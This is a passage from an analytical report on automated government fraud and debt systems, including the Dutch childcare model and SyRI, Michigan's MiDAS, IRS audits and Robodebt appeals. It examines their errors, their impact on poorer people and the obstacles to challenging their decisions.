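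The parliamentary committee of 2020 mostly blamed harsh legislation and its rigid application, and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax authorities. A second parliamentary inquiry, which reported in February 2024, was more critical of the model. It found that the benefits office had not corrected the model for bias and had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud, and that using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the office, summarises these findings.

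The office's figures suggest that the model did not select most of the victims. It selected 20,022 childcare claimants between 2014 and 2019, and by January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, at least provisionally. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, so the model had selected at most about 23% of the recognised victims. This excludes 2013, for which the records are incomplete. Some victims the model did not select may still have come under suspicion partly because of a risk score that the office passed to its investigators.

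The benefits office also tested whether officials were harsher on claimants whom the model had selected. Its staff compared 600 of these claimants' childcare files with 600 that the office had selected only because the benefit was large, and found that officials had treated the two groups much alike. Staff had chosen some of the files for the comparison because the parent was a recognised victim. Without those files, 146 of the 500 claimants selected by the model were victims, compared with 145 of the other 500. However, officials put 233 of the model's claimants under special scrutiny for future claims, compared with 186 of the others.

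This is useful evidence that the model did not make officials harsher. But the study can't show whether benefits were stopped or reduced more often in the cases the model selected, because staff deliberately chose equal numbers of stopped, reduced, unchanged and increased benefits for each group. Staff also did not judge whether any of the decisions were correct.

Much depended on what happened after selection, as a comparison with rent benefit shows. The office used a version of the same model for both benefits, but 11.8% of selected childcare cases led to an "intent or gross negligence" label, compared with 0.9% of selected rent cases. The office's study suggests this may be because a rule attached the label to debts above a certain amount. Childcare benefits were nearly five times as large on average, so childcare debts exceeded that amount more easily.

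The debts were therefore probably so large mostly because of the law and the way officials and courts applied it. Officials' own suspicions also account for much of the discrimination. The model counted people with dual nationality as Dutch, so its citizenship indicator cannot explain why the tax authorities investigated them more often. But the model did help decide who faced these rules, and it disproportionately selected single parents, people on low incomes and recent immigrants. If the office had chosen the same number of claims at random, it would have spread the checks more evenly, but a parent who could not document €200 would still have had to repay €9,000.

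## How did Michigan's MiDAS system find fraud where there was none?

MiDAS went live in October 2013 and cost about $47 million, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, Government Technology's reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation. Its accusations were more serious than Robodebt's because it determined that people had lied to get money as well as received too much. Michigan could therefore add a 400% penalty to a debt, while the Australian department added 10%.

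Michigan planned MiDAS when the state was short of money. Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that unemployment peaked at 15.3% and the Unemployment Insurance Agency came to owe the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor general also found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

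CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that the state hired to help plan the system, thought staff were too reluctant to find fraud because they considered the penalty harsh. It urged the agency to change this, but still proposed that the software only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to overrule the software. But the state's tender, which CSG helped to write, required a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention", according to a March 2021 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. If someone had not answered a questionnaire, the system was to decide the case on the information it already had. A software company, FAST Enterprises, built MiDAS around decision rules that the agency supplied.

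### What triggered a case

People on unemployment benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and employers told the agency what they had paid workers and why those workers had left. The software could open a case if the employer's account conflicted with the claimant's or if the claimant's own reports were inconsistent, according to *Zynda v. Arwood*, a 2016 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by claimants, a union and a legal-aid group.

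Employers and workers also disagreed about matters other than wages. The reason for leaving a job matters because Michigan does not pay benefits to people who quit without good cause or were fired for misconduct. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first named claimant in the Cahoo case, came under suspicion because a former employer said she had quit voluntarily. Khadija Cole, another of the five claimants, came under suspicion over vacation pay for a single week. The claimants in the Zynda case complained that in such disputes the agency presumed the worker's account was false.

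Some mismatches came from simple arithmetic. Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, describes a part-time worker named Martin whose employer paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided her pay by two. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and MiDAS recorded the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

### How silence became proof of a lie

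When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits, and why they had believed they were entitled to them. The questionnaire contained no details of what they had supposedly got wrong.

Unlike the agency's previous questionnaire, the new one didn't include facts about the allegation or a warning that anyone who didn't reply would be found to have committed fraud, according to a December 2020 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. CSG had wanted the new form to make clear that it concerned fraud and how much money was at stake, but had also suggested cutting some of the answers that led to an innocent outcome, such as blaming a mistake. The agency ignored the advice about clarity and wrote multiple-choice answers that the software could easily process.

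An overpayment is fraud only if the person meant to mislead the agency. MiDAS could not determine intent, but its rules treated a missing reply or certain ticked answers as proof of it. One wrong tick could lead to a fraud finding even if the person had also indicated that they had not deliberately given false information.

A missing reply is poor evidence that someone intended to commit fraud. Kristen Mendyk, another claimant in the Cahoo case, had moved, and the agency sent the questionnaires to her old address. According to her file, the software moved her cases from "pending" to "closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Hyon Pak answered three questionnaires in 2012 and ignored two more because he thought they were duplicates. More than two years later, the agency issued four fraud findings against him, which it eventually reversed.

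Even people who replied could lose their case as if they hadn't. Government Technology reports that Nathan Gazza faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a system whose scanned pages MiDAS could not read. A judge reversed the fraud finding against him in January 2015.

The agency also had trouble moving records from its 30-year-old mainframe into MiDAS. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported quitting his job in August 2013, and the agency refused him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then accused him of fraud, which makes sense only if the system did not have his report. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had a problem with converted data, but CSG's 2014 reports describe cases for which the original documents no longer existed.

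When the software decided a case alone, claimants' explanations in their own words could make no difference, because its rules depended on the boxes they ticked. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the text of a 2023 appeals court ruling, notes that the questionnaire also invited claimants to add a statement and evidence, which is the best defence of it. This would have been a safeguard if an official had read what they wrote.

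### Income spreading

Michigan made the same mistake as Robodebt, known there as income spreading. The evidence for it comes from the Cahoo case and from the agency itself, because the Zynda and Bauserman cases were mainly about whether claimants had received proper notice and a chance to be heard.

In its 2018 ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the claimants' allegation that MiDAS divided a person's total income for a quarter evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. By 2021 the court had seen CSG's report, which recommended that the agency "prorate earnings" when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The agency adopted the recommendation, and the judge called the result "falsified evidence".

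In Khadija Cole's case, the agency decided that she had earned exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, a full quarter of 13 weeks, for a total of $9,534.85. The court accepted the identical weekly figures as evidence of income spreading, although someone on a fixed salary could also earn the same amount every week.

The most convincing evidence comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's own report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published that May, on the fraud findings it had reversed so far that year. In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had originally averaged wages over an entire quarter. The US Department of Labor had since forbidden it to use an average to show that someone had worked in a week for which they had reported no wages.

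Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and receives $250 a week in benefits for the other eight. The worker correctly reports no earnings for those eight weeks. The employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so the worker's eight truthful reports look false. If $500 a week is too much to qualify for any benefit, the worker appears to have received 8 × $250 = $2,000 by lying.

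MiDAS averaged income over a quarter, while Robodebt averaged it over a year. Robodebt's software first found a mismatch between two yearly totals, then used averaging to turn it into a debt. In Michigan, averaging could also create the mismatch, because the software compared a claimant's true report with an average weekly wage the claimant had not earned. Weekly wage records prevent this error. When the state settled the Zynda case, it promised to keep obtaining records showing which week wages belong to, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

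### The fourfold penalty

The penalty for fraud was four times the overpayment if it was $500 or more, and double the overpayment if it was less. The worker in the example would therefore owe the $2,000 plus an $8,000 penalty, or $10,000 before interest, which is as much as the worker would receive in 40 weeks on benefits. Raising the alleged overpayment from $499 to $500 increased the total owed from $1,497 to $2,500.

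The agency collected these sums from tax refunds and wages, and the penalties and interest went into a state fund.

Michigan penalized Patti Jo Cahoo $28,380 for an alleged overpayment of $7,095. She learned the full amount from her credit report, after a lawyer had suggested she might need to file for bankruptcy. The state's penalties were the highest of their kind in the country, according to Government Technology, and some of the accused also faced criminal charges.

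In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state. The ruling describes how the agency billed Grant Bauserman for $19,910 in December 2014. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015, before resolving the dispute. That September, it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits and had hidden nothing.

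Other cases are less clear. Kristen Mendyk conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The agency charged her $9,355 for the overpayment, $22,702 in penalties and $691.15 in interest, and over about two years it collected $5,983.71. In 2017, during her bankruptcy, she signed a settlement in which she admitted fraud and agreed to pay $6,793.70. Cole also admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy. These admissions are evidence against the two women, but not very strong evidence. Mendyk's settlement was for about a fifth of her original bill, so she had a strong reason to sign whether or not she had lied.

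### What the 93% measures

By August 2015, when the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases, the system had flagged 53,633 of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review*. In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 that the computer had decided alone. It reversed about 21,000 of these, or 93%. Carr and Government Technology both call this the system's error rate, but the reviews that followed gave lower figures:

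| Review | Type of case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| January to May 2017 | Some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final totals, August 2017 | Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final totals cover every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, including cases from the earlier reviews. Of these 62,784 cases, the state reversed about 44,100, or 70%. It counted another 4,955 that people had resolved through appeals. The total is well above the original 53,633, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency did not explain the difference when it announced the results.

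The state therefore reversed a larger share of the first cases it reviewed than of the rest. If all 22,427 were among the 40,195 that the computer decided alone, the state must have reversed only about three-quarters of the others to reach an overall reversal rate of 85%.

The agency did not explain why findings that involved staff held up better. An investigator could have contacted the claimant or the employer and obtained real evidence, but in some cases staff did much less. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old answers and opened the files, and the software closed them about four hours later. Staff involvement also did little to prevent income spreading, which accounted for most of the reversals the agency reported in May 2017. The cases that went to investigators may have been different from the start, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not show how many errors the investigators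 prevented.

The 93% is the share of computer-made fraud findings in the first group reviewed that the state would no longer defend. It shows that the agency had been punishing people for deliberate fraud without evidence of intent. In most reversals the person had still been overpaid, so the figure does not mean that 93% of the accused owed nothing. It also leaves out everyone MiDAS never accused, so it does not measure the chance that the system would wrongly accuse someone on benefits.

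A reversal does not prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some of these claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, although the agency was right to drop accusations it could not support. The findings the state confirmed are also uncertain. In 15% of the reversals announced in May 2017, the agency changed its decision because it had reached the claimant and learned something new. People it couldn't reach had no such chance to correct the record.

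The number of people wrongly accused is uncertain too. Carr puts it at about 40,000, but in May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave that figure for everyone whose case was under review, including those it had accused correctly. The final count of people with a case was 49,910. Some had several cases, so the reversals, about 44,100 in all, must cover fewer people than that.

### Michigan's systems since MiDAS

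After August 2015 the agency kept using MiDAS but had staff make the fraud decisions. It replaced the system on 9 November 2026 with a new platform called MiUI. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that claimants must now confirm their eligibility every week instead of every two weeks. This could make it easier to assign earnings to the right week if employers' records are weekly too. However, claimants can no longer file a new claim by phone or use the automated phone line to confirm their eligibility, which is a drawback for anyone who struggles with online accounts. Officials say that automating routine work will give staff more time for complicated claims.

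The state hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build MiDAS's replacement, according to Carr. Deloitte also runs Michigan's separate system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes and some people with disabilities. *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026), an investigation for KFF Health News, found that this system had wrongly denied coverage to disabled residents. Deloitte's contracts for it have been worth about $768 million since 2006, and at least 25 states have hired the company to build or run systems that control access to benefits.

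These errors kept people from getting help, whereas those of MiDAS led to accusations of fraud. Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease and takes eight medications a day, applied for Medicaid in 2025 after losing her private insurance. The state turned her down, and she paid hundreds of dollars for her medicines herself. An attorney who helped her overturn the decision blamed an IT error.

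## Do such systems fall on poor people more than on rich ones, and why?

The three systems checked only people who had claimed benefits, so few of the people accused could have been rich. It is harder to tell whether poorer claimants fared worse than better-off ones in the same scheme, or whether governments are more lenient with wealthier people when they automate checks on them.

The best income data come from the Netherlands. The childcare benefit claimants whom the model selected and officials then checked had, on average, less than 40% of the income of all recipients. High earners can claim this benefit too, so this is a fair comparison of poorer and richer people in one scheme. But the model selected fewer than a quarter of the recognised victims, and the others may have had different incomes.

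In Australia the benefits were means-tested, so almost everyone accused had been on a low income at some point. Some no longer were, because many had left benefits before the department pursued them. Averaging annual income over 26 fortnights harmed people who had moved between work and benefits. It could not create a debt for people who had earned nothing all year, because their average was also zero, so in this respect the poorest recipients were the safest.

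Michigan's unemployment insurance was not means-tested. A well-paid engineer who lost a job could claim it, and MiDAS could flag the engineer for fraud as easily as a cleaner. Many of those accused had little money by the time the state sought repayment, but they had not necessarily been poor before.

The three cases support, to different degrees, the claim that such systems fall more on poor people than on rich ones, but none shows why. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several causes, which are easy to confuse.

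### Dependence on the state

People who need a benefit have to tell the state about their earnings, their household and often their health. In *Extreme poverty and human rights*, Alston (2019), writing as the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, warned that claimants may in effect have to give up their privacy to get social security. He also argued that the state should answer to citizens for their standard of living, but that digital systems had helped to reverse this, so that claimants increasingly have to convince the state that they deserve help.

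Alston drew on the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, whose book *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes three systems used to make decisions about poor people in the United States. One model scored calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It relied on the county's records, which covered families who had used public services such as drug treatment or mental health care. A family that paid for a private therapist or clinic left no such record. The model therefore had far more information about poor parents, and some of it counted against them.

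A separate Dutch system from the childcare model, called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication), took this much further. It looked for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. The fullest account of it is The Hague District Court's judgment *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), which ended its use.

SyRI grew out of earlier data matching. In 2005 a project called Waterproof used water companies' consumption figures to check the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Between 2008 and 2014, the Dutch authorities used SyRI or its precursors in 22 anti-fraud projects. A law that took effect in 2014 then gave the system a formal basis and allowed it to combine 17 categories of data:

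- work, tax, property, pensions and debts
- benefits, grounds for refusing benefits, and duties to look for work
- housing, identity, education and health insurance
- fines and sanctions, past compliance with the law, civic integration duties, business activities and permits

The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that SyRI could not use.

Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authorities, would ask the social affairs minister to run a project. A data agency combined their files, replaced names and addresses with codes, and compared the records with a risk model. Each warning sign was worth points, and rarer signs were worth more. The government gave the example of a person who received welfare as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. If a person's total passed a threshold, the agency restored the name and sent the file to government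 analysts, who decided whether the case deserved investigation.

If they thought it did, the minister issued a "risk report", which could stay on a register for two years. Nobody had to tell the person concerned. The government announced each project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether they were on the register, but they would have had to suspect it first. The risk model was secret, and the government refused to explain it even in court. As Human Rights Watch (2020) pointed out, this made it nearly impossible to challenge a decision to investigate.

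After the law took effect, the authorities ran five SyRI projects, and the government confirmed at the hearing that they had used the system only in so-called problem districts. The civil society groups that brought the case, supported by a trade union federation and Alston, argued that this stigmatised everyone who lived there. Inspectors who look only in poor districts will find fraud only there, and their results will seem to confirm that they chose the right places.

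On 5 February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that agencies may use risk profiles. But it held that the law did not strike a fair balance, because nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI chose people. The court saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background, and it could not judge whether the government had dealt with that risk because the system was secret. Human analysts checked for false positives, but this did not solve the problem because their method was secret too. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. Rotterdam and several other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

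The ruling is limited evidence about poverty, because the court decided the case on privacy and transparency and did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It also said that using the system only in problem districts is not necessarily disproportionate. Still, the choice of districts is the clearest sign that the authorities concentrated on poor people, and officials made that choice before any software ran.

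### Irregular income

People on low incomes are also more likely to have earnings that don't match the state's records. Whiteford found that very few of the Australian recipients with earnings had steady pay.

A consultant or a shop owner may have equally uneven earnings, but these seldom cause the same trouble. Income tax normally depends on a whole year's income, so it makes little difference which month the money arrived. Benefits depend on income over a shorter period, so the timing matters more for claimants with irregular work.

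Wealthier people can suffer from a bad assumption too, as a Dutch tax on savings and investments shows. From 2017, the tax authorities assumed that everyone with the same amount of wealth held the same mix of savings and investments, and taxed the return that mix was supposed to produce instead of the return people actually made.

Suppose someone had €100,000 in a savings account that paid 0.2% in 2017. The first €25,000 was exempt. The authorities assumed that the other €75,000 had returned 2.87%, or about €2,153, and taxed that amount at 30%. The saver owed about €646 on an account that had earned €200.

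On 24 December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the tax violated the right to property and the ban on discrimination when it was based on a higher return than the person had made. The error is similar to Robodebt's, since both times the state replaced a person's real income with a figure from a formula. But the saver in the example was €446 poorer after tax, still had nearly all of the €100,000, and had not been accused of anything. People with little wealth did not pay the tax at all.

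Savers could also act together, because Dutch law allows the tax authorities to decide many similar objections as a group. Savers used this procedure to get their case to the Supreme Court. Even so, the government compensated only people who had objected in time or whose tax bills were not yet final.

### Small debts that are cheap to pursue

An agency with few skilled staff may check many poor people instead of a few rich ones, even if it has nothing against the poor. A wealthy person's tax return may take a specialist months to examine, and the taxpayer can hire specialists too. Poor people's debts may be small, but an agency that already pays someone a benefit or tax refund can collect the debt by keeping that money.

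The best evidence comes from audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. The credit is in effect a benefit paid through the tax system, and it tops up the wages of low-paid workers, including those who owe no income tax. The IRS often freezes a claimant's refund during an audit, and eligible people can lose the credit because they cannot get through the process, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*.

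In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits. They estimated taxpayers' race, which the IRS does not record, and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Audits are rare, so the absolute gap was only 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points in the study's 2023 version, according to the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing. Black taxpayers made 21% of the claims for the earned income tax credit but received 43% of the audits of those claims, according to Nonprofit Quarterly.

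The study measured race, not income, but its explanation matters for both. Much of the gap among people claiming the credit came from the IRS's policy decision to have its selection software look for wrongly claimed credits, the kind of mistake that low-paid people make, instead of all unpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues calculated that if the IRS audited the same number of credit claimants but chose them by total unpaid tax, it would audit a smaller share of Black taxpayers. It would also examine more business income and detect more underpayment, though each audit would cost more.

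Tax audits of poor people appear to be less profitable than audits of rich people. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (2023), Boning, Hendren and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. They used the IRS's internal records of what each audit had cost and recovered. The average audit cost $6,418 and initially brought in $14,283, according to *Comparative Returns on IRS Audits by Income Groups*, a summary by NBER, the research organisation that published the study.

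Most of the return came from the extra tax that people paid in the years after an audit. The researchers could measure this effect because the IRS picks some taxpayers for audit at random, and they found it was worth at least three times as much as the original audit. Without it, the advantage of auditing rich people is smaller, though Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) still put the initial return at $3.20 per dollar for people between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles.

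The $5 figure comes from in-person audits and may not apply to postal audits, which the IRS uses for most of its checks on the tax credit. But if the IRS had only wanted to raise money, it would have had good reason to audit more high earners. Its audit rate for millionaires instead fell by 61% between 2010 and 2018, while the agency complained that it lacked the resources for complicated returns. A manager who has to complete a certain number of audits this year with inexperienced staff will choose the cheap ones, even if the expensive ones would bring in more.

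The IRS promised in 2023 to cut audits of the tax credit and concentrate on high earners, using extra money Congress granted the year before. It lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency. The loss makes the promise harder to keep, because complex audits need experienced staff. The IRS generally has three years after a return is filed to demand more tax, so nobody can yet calculate final audit rates for returns filed in 2025 and 2026.

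### Little expected resistance

The most political explanation is that governments use these systems on poor people because poor people have little power to resist. Alston argued that governments impose conditions and intrusions on welfare recipients that better-off people would never accept, and attributed this to the recipients' "relative deprivation and powerlessness". Eubanks makes a similar argument about "low-rights environments", where officials expect few demands for accountability and can therefore try out new forms of surveillance.

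This is difficult to test because officials rarely write down that they expect no resistance. But in 2026 an Australian agency sent automated demands to people with more influence, which at least allows a comparison.

Australian employers must pay into their workers' retirement funds, known as superannuation, and owe a charge if they pay late or too little. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) uses data matching to find those who do and sends them what it calls "nudge" letters. Tse (2026) reports in *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* that a restructuring expert collected more than 30 letters warning small-business owners of a possible audit unless they paid or proved the data wrong. The letters reverse the burden of proof, much as Robodebt did.

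*‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in* (Tse, 2026) reported that accountants were already complaining in September. The opposition's treasury spokesman took up the issue, and senators questioned the ATO about it on 28 October. On 17 November, about eight weeks after the September report, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, confirmed that the ATO had paused the letters while it improved its processes (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). Robodebt, by contrast, continued for nearly three years after the public outcry of early 2017.

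The ATO responded to criticism of its letters unusually fast, which suggests that the employers had influence. The Tax Ombudsman's *Letters from the ATO* (2025) found that the ATO could take several years to consider feedback on its communications and make changes. The employers had accountants who could recognise a bad calculation, a trade press that reported their complaints, and politicians willing to repeat them. They could also stage visible protests. *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown* (Santhebennur, 2026) reported that a convoy of lorries circled Parliament House in late November in a campaign about the ATO's pursuit of small businesses' debts.

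But there is also evidence that Robodebt had made the government more careful. Critics compared the letters to Robodebt, a comparison that nobody could have made in 2017 and that ministers would want to avoid. *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime* (Brownlee, 2026) reports that, months before the complaints, the ATO had promised not to act on every mismatch under new rules for paying superannuation, and to be lenient with employers who corrected honest mistakes quickly. *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations* (Santhebennur, 2026) reports that the ATO also denied using AI to decide what taxpayers owed.

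If the government had learned a general lesson, it should have shown the same care towards people with less influence. The opinion piece *After Robodebt, why did the ATO remove a protection*, in Pearls and Irritations, expresses doubt that the government has learned it. The piece criticises the ATO for changing its treatment of old, suspended tax debts in a way that exposed people over 70. This is one critic's view of one policy, but it is the right kind of evidence for judging whether the government learned that lesson.

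Money may also explain part of the difference. The government had counted on Robodebt for billions of dollars in savings, so stopping it would have created a budget shortfall. Unpaid superannuation belongs mostly to workers, so pausing the letters costs the government much less.

Influence is probably the main reason, because the employers' complaints reached Parliament within weeks and the ATO could already have learned from Robodebt when it designed the letters. But one case can't settle the question, and many of the employers ran small firms and were hardly rich.

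These letters also matter to workers. Of the A$120 billion in superannuation due each year, employers leave more than A$7 billion unpaid. The ATO (2025) reported issuing over 200,000 reminders and prompts in 2024–25 and said that A$1.1 billion in unpaid superannuation had gone back to nearly a million people's funds. Stopping a faulty system helps the employers it wrongly accuses but may also leave an underpaid cleaner without a pension contribution.

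### Evidence against the claim

Automation can also get money to poor people. American states compare school enrolment lists with records of families who receive food assistance, and children on both lists get free school meals without their parents applying. This is data matching, as in Robodebt, and it uses the same sort of personal information. When a mistake occurs, usually a child has to apply in the ordinary way or a school gives away some lunches. Alston accepted that digital technology could do a great deal for poor people, but complained that governments had given astonishingly little attention to such uses.

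Poor people were also treated unfairly before computers. Alston cites the legal scholar Charles Reich, who wrote in the 1960s that the state controlled American welfare recipients in ways it did not control other citizens. Human caseworkers can also be biased. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of invented clients who had broken a rule, and varied the clients' names to suggest different ethnic backgrounds. Including something discreditable, such as an earlier penalty, made the managers more likely to recommend cutting the benefits of Black and Latina clients, but not those of white clients. The state's real records showed the same pattern for Black clients and mixed results for Latinas.

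The Dutch officials who searched for fraud by nationality did not need a model to do it, so replacing software with caseworkers would not necessarily make the system fairer. Software's main effect is to increase the number of people an agency can accuse. The Australian department could not have expanded its reviews so fast if officers had read every file.

Britain's subpostmasters, who ran local post offices as self-employed businesspeople, are the hardest case for the claim. Many had put their savings into their shops, and few were poor. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office relied on its faulty Horizon accounting software to accuse them of taking money that had never gone missing. Courts convicted more than 900 people, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office itself prosecuted. Others paid the supposed shortfalls themselves. Some were imprisoned or went bankrupt, which is worse than what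 most people suffered under Robodebt.

The subpostmasters had more money than most benefit recipients but were in a similar position. The Post Office controlled the records, their contracts made them responsible for losses, and they could lose their livelihood if they refused to pay. They often could not get the data that would have cleared them. The case shows that people who are not poor can also be powerless against such a system, and that some savings and standing in the community are not enough to stop it quickly.

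### What remains of the claim

Automated systems are not inherently worse for poor people. A formula can also overtax people with savings or ruin a shopkeeper, and the kind of data matching used to find debts can also help get food to children.

Automated accusations do the most harm to people who depend on the organisation that accuses them, especially if it controls the evidence and can take their money before a hearing. People with little money are in that position far more often than others, and they have less to live on while they argue. They also tend to have the kind of income that produces mismatches between records. People who are not poor can be in the same position, which is why a subpostmaster could suffer as badly as a benefit recipient and why Robodebt could reach people who had long since found a job.

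The evidence is stronger for some causes than for others. Irregular income clearly produced false debts in Australia and Michigan. The IRS research is good evidence that agencies choose people who are cheap to pursue over those who would bring in more money. It is plausible that agencies also choose people who won't fight back, but the evidence for this is mostly comparisons such as the one with the employers' letters. None of this research compares how often automated systems wrongly accuse rich and poor people who are equally likely to have done something wrong. That would require re-examining random samples of both groups' cases, including people the systems never flagged.

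## Why did so few of the accused overturn the decisions against them?

Australians who challenged an averaged debt at a tribunal usually won the argument, but hardly anyone got that far. The Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn the department's decisions, doubted a debt because the department had averaged the person's income, and 114 in which it accepted the averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, calculates that only one in 2,000 of the 794,000 Robodebts reached the tribunal. The Commission's 545 cases amount to about one in 1,000 averaged debts, using the lower estimate of 567,000 such debts.

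Few of the reversals in Michigan came from appeals either. Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, while the state later reversed about 44,100 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would account for only about a tenth of the overturned findings. The 93% and 85% reversal rates for MiDAS come from the state's later reviews, not from appeals.

### Australia: private victories

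A person who disputed a Robodebt first had to ask the department to review it. An official could reconsider the decision, and then an authorised review officer who had played no part in making it could change it. The person could apply to the two-tier tribunal only after this internal review, and could then appeal to the Federal Court only on questions of law.

Many people did not get past the first step of challenging a debt. Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, reports evidence that the department refused to review debts unless the person supplied payslips or bank statements. By 2018 the oldest of these documents were more than seven years old. Some people felt pressured to borrow money or draw on their retirement savings to pay. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) describes recipients who had done nothing wrong but assumed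 the department knew what it was doing and tried to repay the debt as fast as they could.

Nobody outside the agency can tell how many people gave up at the internal review stage. Services Australia does not publish the number of internal reviews, their outcomes or how long they take, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, a 2025 consultation document from an official advisory body. The law sets no deadline for finishing a review. The council also cites reports that staff refused people a formal review or steered them towards a less formal reassessment.

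People who persisted with an appeal could win. Terry Carney, the law professor who wrote both works cited above, was also a part-time member of the tribunal. On 8 March 2017 he ruled that averaged tax-office data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had the power to obtain. He ruled against averaging four more times that year.

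The department did not appeal, and went on averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal's second tier would have decided an appeal in public. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish the decisions, so the next person with the same problem was unlikely to find out that anyone had won. The next tribunal member might not know either because, according to the Attorney-General's Department, the department did not mention the earlier rulings.

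This secrecy probably made the tribunal less consistent, and the department took advantage of that by rejecting Carney's reasoning on the grounds that not every member had adopted it. But the Royal Commission found that the 114 decisions in favour of averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful.

The government had one respectable reason not to appeal, since an appeal would have put a benefit recipient through a second hearing against it. The Royal Commission doubted that this was the real motive, and thought the department should in any case have weighed it against the legality of the whole scheme. In a 2018 case, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for social security law, began an appeal and then dropped it. A government lawyer had noted that the case would bring the question of legality into the open and undermine the scheme's "whole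 approach".

Some officials saw what the rulings could lead to. The Goulburn Post quotes an email from one warning that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box". Yet Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Her branch had included it in a list of relevant cases sent to the department's chief lawyer, though no manager could read all of the thousands of social security cases the tribunal decides each year.

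Bill Shorten, the minister for government services when the Royal Commission reported, told parliament that government lawyers had never offered a legal argument for averaging in more than 500 tribunal cases (Shorten, in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). He put the number of adverse rulings at 424, slightly below the 431 reported elsewhere. The department usually takes no part in first-tier hearings, which helps explain why the lawyers offered no argument, but their silence also meant that nobody tested the department's legal position.

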